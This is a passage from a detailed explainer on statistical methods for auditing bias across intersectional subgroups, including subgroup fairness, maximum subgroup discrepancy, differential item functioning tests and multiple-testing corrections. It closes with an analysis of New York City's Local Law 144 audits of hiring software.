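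Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. One contains 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. The 18 protected attributes mostly describe each community's racial makeup. The procedure reduced unfairness in false positive rates from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the communities, this is equivalent to reducing a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

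Equalising false positive rates on single attributes left much more subgroup unfairness than the full procedure did in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, which contains law students, it worked nearly as well. Kearns and colleagues measured all these results on the training data, so the experiments do not show how well the fairness carries over to new cases.

The Auditor can also miss the worst subgroup, so the unfairness it finds is a lower bound. To check whether it had missed one, Kearns and colleagues limited the crime data to two protected attributes and measured a grid of 400 subgroups directly. The greatest unfairness in the grid fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 during training, so the Auditor had not missed anything large. With 18 attributes, such a grid would be far too big to check.

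### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, replace the fallible search with one that can prove it has found the worst subgroup. Their measure compares two datasets, such as training data and a census, or the people an employer selected and those it rejected. *Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (MSD) is the largest value of

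|subgroup's share of the first dataset − subgroup's share of the second dataset|

over every combination of attribute values, including those that leave some attributes open.

In the example with 10,000 applicants, the subgroup of 50 supplies five of the 5,000 people selected (0.1%) and 45 of the 5,000 rejected (0.9%). Its discrepancy is 0.008, four times its unfairness under Kearns and colleagues' definition. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that the first measure always equals the second divided by

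P(selected) × P(rejected).

This divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both measures identify the same subgroup as the worst treated. MSD can therefore also miss bias against small minorities.

The size weighting makes MSD easy to misread. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) give an artificial example in *humancompatible.detect*, which describes a free toolkit for computing MSD. A classifier accepts the same proportion of every race and every age group, but rejects all "blue" people aged 18 or under. The toolkit gives this group a value of 0.111, which is the difference between its share of all rejected people and its share of all accepted people. The gap in acceptance rates between this group and everyone else is much larger, because the classifier accepts no one in the group.

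### Why each attribute adds only a fixed number of records

For one subgroup, the probability that its measured share is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), where N is the number of records. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 3^k subgroups, so the probability that at least one share is wrong by that much is at most 3^k times this bound. To offset the factor of 3^k, Nε² has to grow in proportion to its logarithm, k log 3. Each new attribute triples the number of subgroups but, for a given ε, adds only a fixed number to the records needed.

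Theorem 3.1 of Němeček and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true MSD exceeds the measured one by at most

4√((2k + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)),

where N is the size of the smaller dataset. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires about 78,000 records in each dataset for ten attributes and 142,000 for 20, although the number of subgroups rises from 59,049 to 3.5 billion. The constants are generous, and the calculation in the previous paragraph gives about 12,000 and 21,000. An attribute with more than two values counts as several yes-or-no attributes.

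A margin of 0.05 is still six times the discrepancy of the subgroup of 50. Reducing it to 0.008 for ten attributes would take about 480,000 records in each dataset, even with the tighter calculation. The linear growth therefore makes it practical to add attributes, but guaranteeing that a search will find bias against very small subgroups remains impractical.

### Finding the subgroup by integer optimisation

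*Mixed-integer optimisation* finds the best solution to a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Němeček and colleagues give each condition, such as "female" or "over 60", a variable that is 1 if the condition is part of the subgroup's definition and 0 if it isn't. Constraints ensure that a record counts as a member only if it meets every included condition. The solver then finds the subgroup with the largest difference between its two shares.

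The solver can rule out subgroups without checking each one. If it can prove that no definition containing certain conditions will beat the best one found so far, it discards every definition that contains them. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case, but if the solver finishes, it has proved that no other subgroup has a larger discrepancy than the one it returns.

Němeček and colleagues tested the method on ten comparisons from a 2018 American census survey, ignoring subgroups with fewer than ten records. In the comparison of Hawaii and Maine, 14 attributes defined 5.77 billion possible subgroups, over 400,000 for each of the 13,837 people in the data. The solver almost always found the worst subgroup within ten minutes, except in 13 runs on three datasets with both many attributes and many records.

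MSD estimates from small samples were also close to those from the full data. By contrast, *total variation*, a standard measure that adds up the differences over all full combinations, often changed by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the smallest and largest samples. Maximum mean discrepancy, another standard measure, was about as stable as MSD but does not identify a subgroup. It also gave similar values, between 0.15 and 0.2, for two pairs of states whose MSDs were about 0.7 and 0.3.

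These comparisons concern who lives in different states, or who has a high income or a job. They are good evidence that the search works, but they don't involve anyone's decisions, so they aren't evidence of bias by a particular employer or model.

### Training by integer optimisation

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses the same search to train classifiers. Limiting the unfairness of every subgroup would require millions of constraints, so the method adds them only when needed. The solver proposes a classifier, and a second search looks for a subgroup whose unfairness exceeds γ. If it finds one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and tries again. In tests on Californian census data, the method never needed more than 47 constraints.

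| Prediction task | Protected attributes | Possible subgroups | Average number constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11.6 million | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18.4 million | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56.0 million | 9.9 |

For each task, the experiments used 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for testing. The limit on unfairness in false positive rates was 0.01, or 0.005 for the mobility task, where an unconstrained classifier already met the higher limit. The constrained classifiers were slightly, sometimes negligibly, less accurate than unconstrained ones. Their unfairness was almost exactly at the limit on the training data and slightly above it on the test data, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

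The paper also compares the method with GerryFair, the software for Kearns and colleagues' procedure. When both searched for linear subgroups in the same data, integer optimisation consistently found greater unfairness. A classifier could therefore pass GerryFair's check without being γ-fair. On the public coverage task, GerryFair produced a less accurate classifier that still exceeded the unfairness limit on the training data.

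*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* extends its warning about fitting noise to this method, which it calls "certainty-blind". The size weighting helps somewhat, since a handful of people cannot contribute 0.01. But searching millions of subgroups can still turn up larger ones that look unfair by chance, and the extra unfairness on the test data suggests that the classifiers partly fitted noise. The method also needs a model simple enough for the solver. The main experiments used linear classifiers, and the solver sometimes had trouble finding a good classifier made of three rules within the time limit.

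### No independence assumption, and no estimate for each person

The search measures each subgroup as a whole, so it works even if group memberships are correlated in any way or a bias falls entirely on one combination of groups. Its guarantees require only that the records are drawn at random from the population of interest and include the protected attributes.

The search gives the auditor one subgroup and a limit on the disparity of the others. If no subgroup's unfairness exceeds γ, no subgroup's disparity exceeds γ divided by its share of the population. With γ = 0.01, the limit is 10 percentage points for a subgroup containing a tenth of the population and 200 for one containing 0.5%, which is too large to rule anything out. The auditor cannot use these results to tell a particular person how much bias they face, or to give each record a weight as Diana and Tolbert do.

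The search may not return the worst-treated subgroup, because it weights each disparity by the subgroup's share of applicants. A 2-point disparity against a fifth of all applicants scores 0.004, twice as much as the 40-point disparity against the subgroup of 50. In the Californian data on travel time, the subgroup with the largest discrepancy was white women, a large group.

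## Testing many small, overlapping groups

A significance test starts from the *null hypothesis* that the process treats a subgroup like everyone else. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. The auditor usually rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%.

Running many such tests produces false alarms. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm across a set of tests. For m independent tests at level α, it is

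1 − (1 − α)^m.

If there are no real differences between groups, 80 independent tests at the 5% level have a 98% chance of producing at least one false positive. This chance is called the *family-wise error rate*. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 80 tests would need a p-value below about 0.0006. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary when tests share people.

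### Bias in exam questions

Test developers check exam questions for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *A Novel Method for Detecting Intersectional DIF* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that DIF is not necessarily bias. Experts review each flagged question to decide whether the difference comes from something the exam isn't meant to measure, such as familiarity with skiing in a maths question.

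A common check is the *Mantel–Haenszel test*, which compares people with the same total score. If 60% of high-income and 50% of low-income test-takers with a score of 12 answer a question correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The test combines the odds ratios across all scores and checks whether the result differs from 1. It is designed for cases where one group has the advantage at every level of ability.

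In *Beg to DIFfer*, An and Kim (2025) simulated how overlapping groups affect this test. Each simulated exam had 20 questions and 1,000 test-takers, divided by income (low or high) and race (Black, White or Other). They ran three tests on the first question: Black against White, low against high income, and Black low-income against White high-income. They varied how many of the high-income test-takers were White rather than Black, and kept each of the other four combinations of income and race at about a sixth of the total.

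### Why the tests depend on one another

In the first simulation, no question had any DIF. Two independent tests at the 5% level would both give a false positive in 0.25% of exams. Joint false positives were far more common in pairs that included the combined comparison, and the race and income tests agreed more often as high income became concentrated among White test-takers.

The table gives approximate correlations between the test results in this design, ignoring the matching on ability.

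| Pair of tests | All six combinations equally common | Almost no Black test-takers have high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Race and income | 0 | 0.47 |
| Race and the combination | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Income and the combination | 0.58 | 0.67 |

When race and income are independent, the race test and the income test are uncorrelated even though they use many of the same people. The combined test is still correlated with both, because everyone in it is also in the other two.

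When an audit compares each group with everyone else, the correlation between two tests is roughly the correlation between the two memberships, so the tests are roughly independent if the memberships are. If the data include only women and men, comparing women with everyone else is the same test as comparing men with everyone else.

The Bonferroni-corrected tests raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of An and Kim's simulated exams, and the rate fell further as the overlap between White and high-income test-takers grew. Keeping the rate below the allowed 5% also means missing more real DIF. With only three tests, though, this loss is limited. The corrected error rate would be 4.9% if the tests were independent and 1.7% if they were all identical.

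### What Bonferroni costs with hundreds of subgroups

Clinical trials offer a larger example. Wang (2026), in *ATHOS*, looked for subgroups of patients who benefited from a treatment in an HIV trial. Eleven characteristics, taken singly and in pairs, gave 221 subgroups of sufficient size. Each test compares treated with untreated patients inside one subgroup, and the correlation between two tests is roughly

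(people in both subgroups) / √(people in the first × people in the second).

If a subgroup of 1,000 lies entirely inside one of 4,000, the correlation is 0.5. The average over the HIV trial's subgroups was 0.27.

Wang used a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. At that rate, a result must be 3.69 standard errors above zero to be significant if the 221 tests are treated as unrelated. Allowing for the overlap lowers this cutoff to 3.48, the same as for about 100 independent tests. If a real effect is 3.5 standard errors, the lower cutoff raises the chance of detecting it from 42% to 51%. In one comparison of treatments, Wang's method confirmed a benefit in 188 subgroups, while Holm's procedure, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, confirmed 179. In another comparison, the counts were 73 and 62. Ignoring the overlap therefore loses some real findings, but the number of subgroups and their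 small size matter more.

### Bias that appears on the wrong attribute

The second problem An and Kim describe, *signal interference*, produces false findings instead of missed ones. In another simulation, they gave high-income test-takers an advantage of 0.3 on the log-odds scale on the first question, which raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 57%. Race had no effect of its own, but the race test flagged the question too often whenever race and income were strongly related. The question appeared to favour whichever group, White or Black, made up most of the high-income test-takers.

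In this design, two thirds of White test-takers have high incomes when almost no Black test-takers do. The average advantage is then 0.2 for White test-takers and close to zero for Black test-takers, and the race test detects the difference. The same mixing made the marginal rates for age and disability misleading in the earlier hiring example. The Bonferroni correction helps little because the gap is real and becomes easier to detect as the sample grows.

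An and Kim also count it as a false finding when the test comparing Black low-income with White high-income test-takers flags this question. It is false only if intersectional DIF means an interaction, as Ren and colleagues define it, because this question has no interaction. But White high-income test-takers are more likely to answer the question correctly than Black low-income test-takers of equal ability, and the gap is the full 0.3 however race and income are related. A developer who wants to know whether the question disadvantages low-income Black test-takers should still want the test to flag it.

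### Simulating all the tests together

An and Kim's remedy for both problems is a *parametric bootstrap*, which uses a fitted model to generate artificial data. To correct for the number of tests, the analyst:

1. Fits a model of the question in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability and the question's difficulty.
2. Uses the model to generate new answers to that question, keeping everyone's demographics and other answers as they were.
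3. Runs all three tests on the new answers and records the smallest p-value.
4. Repeats this many times, and takes as each test's corrected p-value the share of the recorded values that are smaller than the original one.

The simulated tests use the same people as the real ones, so no formula for the dependence between tests is needed. In the simulations, the family-wise error rate was about 5% at every degree of overlap.

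To correct for signal interference, the analyst adds the estimated income effect to the model before generating the answers. The race result then counts as significant only if it is larger than the income effect would usually produce. This brought the error rate for the race and combined tests back to about 5%.

The second correction requires the analyst to decide which attribute is the real source. An and Kim recommend making this decision before seeing the results. When they applied the correction only to exams where the income test was significant, it became too strict, because chance had exaggerated the income effect in those exams. If race and income both have real effects, the estimate for income absorbs part of the effect of race, and the method detects the race effect too rarely. An and Kim suspect that in many earlier studies that found DIF on both race and income, one of the two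 would not have been significant if the analyst had controlled for the other.

These conditions favoured the bootstrap, because its model had the same form as the one that generated the data, and most combinations contained about 167 people. Resampling can fail badly in small subgroups. In one of Wang's simulations, with 200 patients, 1,497 subgroups and no treatment effect, a different kind of bootstrap produced false positives in 40% of trials instead of the intended 2.5%. Wang therefore confirms a subgroup only if the bootstrap and a permutation test, which reshuffles who received the treatment, both reject the null hypothesis. Requiring both tests reduced the false positive rate to 2.6%.

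*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses a bootstrap to compute a lower limit on every subgroup's disparity, with all the limits holding at once at the chosen confidence level. This guarantee also relies on a large sample. Rescaling the limits makes them informative for smaller subgroups but looser for the largest.

### One test per question

Comparing every pair of subgroups requires many tests, and the toolkit *meval* (2025) warns that correcting for them makes an audit likely to miss sizeable differences. But in *Traditional vs Intersectional DIF Analysis* (2024), which used real exam results from nearly 20,000 American students in grade 11, intersectional tests still flagged more questions than single-attribute tests after a correction for the extra comparisons.

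Ren and colleagues apply the idea behind MAIHDA to each question's difficulty. They test only whether the variance of the subgroups' interactions is zero, which requires one decision per question instead of a comparison for each pair of subgroups. In simulations with 10 or 40 subgroups of 50 or 100 people each, the method worked well except with 10 subgroups of 50. It was poor at detecting DIF that changes with ability.

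They then applied it to 19 science questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using data from 7,002 students in 32 subgroups defined by country, sex and parents' education. Most versions of the model flagged the same four questions. An existing method based on total scores flagged six, including only three of those four, so the choice of model still affects which questions the experts review.

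Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise differential item functioning (DIF) across all subgroups at once. *Culturally Responsive Measurement*, a 2026 dissertation, reports that such a classifier detected over 90% of DIF in simulations with ten groups and raised fewer false alarms than existing intersectional methods.

### A test that adapts to the size of the subgroup

Small subgroups are hard to test reliably, even when an auditor runs only one test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes two tests of whether a classifier selects members of a subgroup at the same rate as everyone else. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected, both inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a *Wald test*, and otherwise a Bayesian one. A subgroup of 2,000 people therefore gets the Bayesian test if the classifier selected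 only 20 of them.

The Wald test divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m),

where p is the selection rate among the subgroup's n members and q is the rate among the m people outside it. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. As in the earlier case of ten rejected applicants, the formula fails when p is 0 or 1.

The Bayesian test uses a Dirichlet prior that adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts. It then draws many sets of selection rates that are plausible given the totals and calculates the gap for each set. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the auditor rejects equal treatment. The table compares the two tests' 95% intervals for a model that predicts high incomes in the Adult census data. Each figure is the gap between a group and everyone else, in percentage points.

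| Subgroup | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 with race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

Using the Wald test, we would conclude with great confidence, from two people, that the model disadvantages the whole subgroup. An ordinary bootstrap gives the same absurd interval, because resampling two rejected people only produces rejected people. The Bayesian interval is suitably wide, but its position depends on the imaginary people added by the prior. Half of those in this subgroup were selected, so the interval lies mostly above zero even though the model predicted a high income for neither girl. When the prior came from the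 training data instead, the upper end fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7.

The switching point hardly matters between 10 and 1,000. Over 20 random splits of the Adult data, the procedure found 1,097 violations with the switch at 30, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with the other values tested in that range. With the switch at 1, the Wald test handled many more small subgroups and the total rose to 1,159. A switch at 1,000 leaves nearly everything to the Bayesian test, so an auditor could use that test throughout and get similar results, though the computation would take longer.

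### What the test found, and what it counts as a violation

The experiments compared the test with a common rule of thumb that flags any gap above 10 percentage points. On the Adult and COMPAS data, the rule flagged some small subgroups whose gaps could easily be noise. It flagged one small COMPAS subgroup in about half of the random splits, while the test never found enough evidence of a violation there. The rule also missed a gap in a large Adult group because it was below 10 points, although the test found the gap significant.

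The Bayesian test also flags gaps that pass under Kearns and colleagues' size weighting. For the earlier subgroup of 50, from which the employer selected only five people, the test estimates a gap of roughly 29 to 46 points. In the experiments, no single limit on the size-weighted measure reproduced the test's results. The two methods therefore disagree, but the experiments can't show which is right because nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets.

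Each subgroup gets its own test at the 5% level. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes the procedure as correcting for the number of subgroups, but the published algorithm contains no such correction. The Adult data have five racial, four age and two sex categories, which combine into up to 89 groups and subgroups. If the model treated them all alike, about four or five would be significant by chance in each split. The procedure flagged about 55, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the total. But these findings overlap, since they include the same gap between men and women twice and many subgroups that share members.

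A significant gap is also weaker evidence of bias here than in the exam tests, which compare people of equal ability. The model for the Adult data predicts income, and people under 18 rarely earn more than $50,000. The procedure can be restricted to people who truly have high incomes, but this leaves fewer people in each subgroup and widens the intervals.

The smallest subgroup in which the test can detect a violation depends on the overall rejection rate. If the process rejects half of all people, the test detects a disadvantage in a ten-person subgroup only if the process rejects at least nine of them. If the process rejects 90% of all people, a subgroup needs at least 35 members for the test to detect a disadvantage, even when every member is rejected, because 35 people treated like everyone else would have a 2.5% chance of all being rejected.

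### Treating each subgroup well enough

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that demanding equality across all subgroups is the wrong goal when there is so much uncertainty. Suppose a model is right for exactly 80% of the people in each of 32 subgroups, and an auditor has records for 100 people in each. The best and worst measured accuracies will still typically differ by about 16 points, so the model would nearly always fail a requirement of equal measured accuracy.

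Testing for equality doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result depends heavily on how much data there is. A test can flag a trivial gap between large subgroups and miss a serious one between small subgroups. For example, a gap of 0.4 points between two subgroups of 100,000 people is significant at the 5% level, while a gap of 11 points between two subgroups of 100 is not.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing whether the model treats each subgroup well enough, instead of comparing subgroups with each other. They sketch a simple hypothesis test that compares the model's accuracy for each subgroup with a fixed standard, such as 80%. For the 32 subgroups, this takes 32 tests instead of 496 pairwise comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, accuracy for a subgroup of 100 people has to fall about 12 percentage points below the standard to be statistically significant, while accuracy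 for two such subgroups has to differ by about 22 points.

Under the proposal, a model also can't pass by getting worse for the subgroups it serves best, as it could under an equality test. But the proposal allows large inequalities between subgroups that meet the standard. A model that is right for 99% of white men and 81% of disabled Black women would pass. A model can also have high accuracy for a subgroup while making the error that matters most. If 15% of a subgroup is qualified and the model rejects everyone in it, the model is still 85% accurate for that subgroup.

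The idea also does not suit every decision. A medical test can be held to the same standard of accuracy for every patient, but hiring has no comparable selection rate that counts as good enough, because places are limited and each applicant's chance depends on how the employer treats the others.

### No evidence of bias, or evidence of fairness

A test that presumes adequate treatment will pass most small subgroups, whether or not the model treats them adequately. With an accuracy standard of 80% and a subgroup of ten people, the auditor can reject adequacy at the 5% level only if the model is wrong about at least five of them. If the model's true accuracy for the subgroup is 70%, the subgroup will still pass 85% of the time. An organisation could exploit this by collecting fewer records.

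The auditor can reverse the burden of proof and presume that the model falls short until the data show otherwise. The smallest subgroups can then never pass, because even a perfect result could be due to chance. A model with an accuracy of only 80% has an 11% chance of being right about all ten people in a subgroup. The table shows both versions for a single subgroup, without correction for multiple tests.

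| People in the subgroup | Chance of showing that a 70% accurate model is below 80% | Chance of showing that a 90% accurate model is above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 0% |
| 50 | 43% | 62% |
| 200 | Over 90% | 99% |

The same objection applies to the size-adaptive test, which presumes equal treatment, and to *significant excess*, a measure that *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on that test. Significant excess is the distance between zero and the nearest end of a subgroup's confidence interval. A gap of 20 points with a margin of ±15 scores 5, and the same gap with a margin of ±25 scores 0 because the interval includes zero. The score indicates how much disparity the data establish, but a subgroup can score 0 either because the process is fair or because the data include very few of its members.

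An auditor can distinguish these cases by allowing three verdicts: below the standard, above it, and undetermined. A subgroup is undetermined when its confidence interval includes the standard. This verdict is more informative than passing the subgroup or leaving it out, an option New York City's rules on hiring software allow for very small categories. The auditor can also estimate how much data a clearer verdict would need. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time for a subgroup, testing it on about 85 people from that subgroup would give an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy exceeds 80%.

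## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers to publish bias figures for combinations of groups. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 5, 2023, bars employers from using an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Such a tool is software that scores, classifies or screens applicants and replaces or substantially assists human judgement. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool.

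The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law requires no particular action based on an audit's results. An employer may keep using a tool whose audit shows a large disparity, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor first calculates each category's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share who score above the median for all applicants. The *impact ratio* is then

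category's rate / highest rate of any category.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations, for a total of 23.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but most readers compare the results with the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline under which US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The lowest impact ratio among the combinations contains the same information as the largest log ratio between subgroup selection rates, which Foulds and colleagues estimated.

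The rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race, so both single-attribute audits would pass the four-fifths rule. The table shows five of the 14 combinations.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
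| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the last category, Native American women, has a ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An exact 95% interval for the group's selection rate runs from 18% to 67%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.3. The rule therefore flags a gap of about 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be noise. It does not flag the gap between Black men and white men, which is about 2.5 standard errors and probably not noise.

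Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates could also change an audit's conclusion. A tool that selects 95% of one group and 80% of another has an impact ratio of 0.84, but it rejects the second group at four times the rate of the first.

### What the 2% rule measures

An auditor "may exclude a category that represents less than 2% of the data" from the impact ratios. The summary must still include the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it. Readers can calculate the missing ratio from these figures.

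The threshold for leaving out a category is based on its share of the data, but the reliability of its selection rate depends on how many people are in it. In an audit of 500,000 applicants, the auditor can leave out a category of 9,500 people, even though the margin of error for its selection rate is only about ±1 percentage point. In an audit of 500 applicants, the auditor must include a category of ten people, even though the margin is ±31 points.

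| Applicants in the audit | Smallest category the auditor must include | 95% margin for a selection rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | 4 | ±49 points |
| 500 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 2,571 | 52 | ±14 points |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | ±1 point |

The first row matches a second example in the rules, in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the combinations each contain four people, or 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must include them. Ten of the 14 impact ratios are below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.33. But with groups of these sizes, at least one ratio would fall below 0.8 more than 99% of the time even if every applicant had the same 50% chance of scoring above the median.

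A tiny category can also distort the ratios of all the others. In the same example, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and every other category's ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

In the larger example, the rule lets the auditor leave out the last three categories in the table. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, so the audit would no longer contain any ratio below 0.8.

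### Reasons for and against the rule

DCWP adopted the exemption because of concerns that small samples have low statistical power and distort the results, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports that auditors use the same argument to exclude a category, saying that a share below 2% is too small for meaningful statistical analysis.

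Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas, want the city to abolish the rule because it can leave out the people most vulnerable to bias. In their figures for New York's population, six of the law's 14 combinations of race and sex fall below 2%: the men and the women who are Native American or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or of two or more races. These six groups total about 250,000 people. People of two or more races make up over 3% of the population, so the audit by race would include them, but the audit by race and sex could leave them out.

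The statistical argument justifies leaving out a category of 17 people, but not one of 9,500. Abolishing the rule would bring large categories back into the audits, but more audits would then publish ratios that are mostly noise. Replacing it with a minimum number of people, such as the 385 needed for a margin of error of ±5 points, would exclude small categories without excluding large ones. The city could also require a margin of error with every ratio, so that auditors could report small categories without misleading readers.

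### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports, 13 of them unique, with entries for 386 impact ratios. The paper reports that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but its count of nine lower ratios would make the share nearly 98%. A fifth of the entries had no ratio because of the 2% rule, and most of these were for Indigenous groups.

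In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contain 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

These results are compatible. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if 3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and fell at random across audits, about half the audits would contain at least one. The absence of low ratios by sex is only weak evidence that the tools treat men and women alike within each race. A low ratio is more likely in a comparison of 14 smaller groups than in a comparison of two large ones, because there are more ratios and each is noisier.

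In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no clear trend in the rest. Either noise in small categories or differing biases among the tools would produce this mixture, and the published ratios alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Auditors also differ in how they calculate the ratio. It is defined as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1 because the auditor had used a different group as the comparison. For two tools, one of which detects plagiarism, being selected was a bad outcome, so a low ratio meant better treatment.

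### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half of them. The rules require auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how including them could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a category has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown category, the category's true selection rate lies between

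s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is the selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to this category and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. The city's larger example has 250 unknown applicants. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the limits are 7/267 and 257/267, or 3% and 96%. If the highest rate stays at 52.2%, their impact ratio could be from 0.05 to 1.84.

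With these limits, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. This is a deliberately extreme case, since the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every category at once. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Missing data affects the smallest categories most, because a few unknown applicants can outnumber the known ones.

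### Pooled data and unrealistic cutoffs

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time, so the audit may include few or none of that employer's own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

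Pooling data from different employers can hide bias completely. Suppose two employers use the same tool with different settings, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women at the first employer, and 30 men and 50 women at the second. The combined selection rate is 40% for both men and women, so the published ratio is 1, even though the ratio at each employer is 0.6.

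For tools that produce scores, the audit counts everyone above the median as a success, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 12 for men and 10 for women. The impact ratio at the median is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 70, it interviews 4.8% of men and 2.3% of women, a ratio of about 0.48.

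Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on it. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so its results couldn't show how the tool treats applicants.

### Which audits become public

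Employers have reasons not to publish a bad result. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a low impact ratio could help applicants or federal regulators bring a more expensive discrimination case. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Wright and colleagues report from these interviews that, in the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

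Employers judge for themselves whether a tool "substantially" assists their decisions, so two companies can use the same software while only one needs an audit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is exempt or breaking the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote their paper. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations,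 Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

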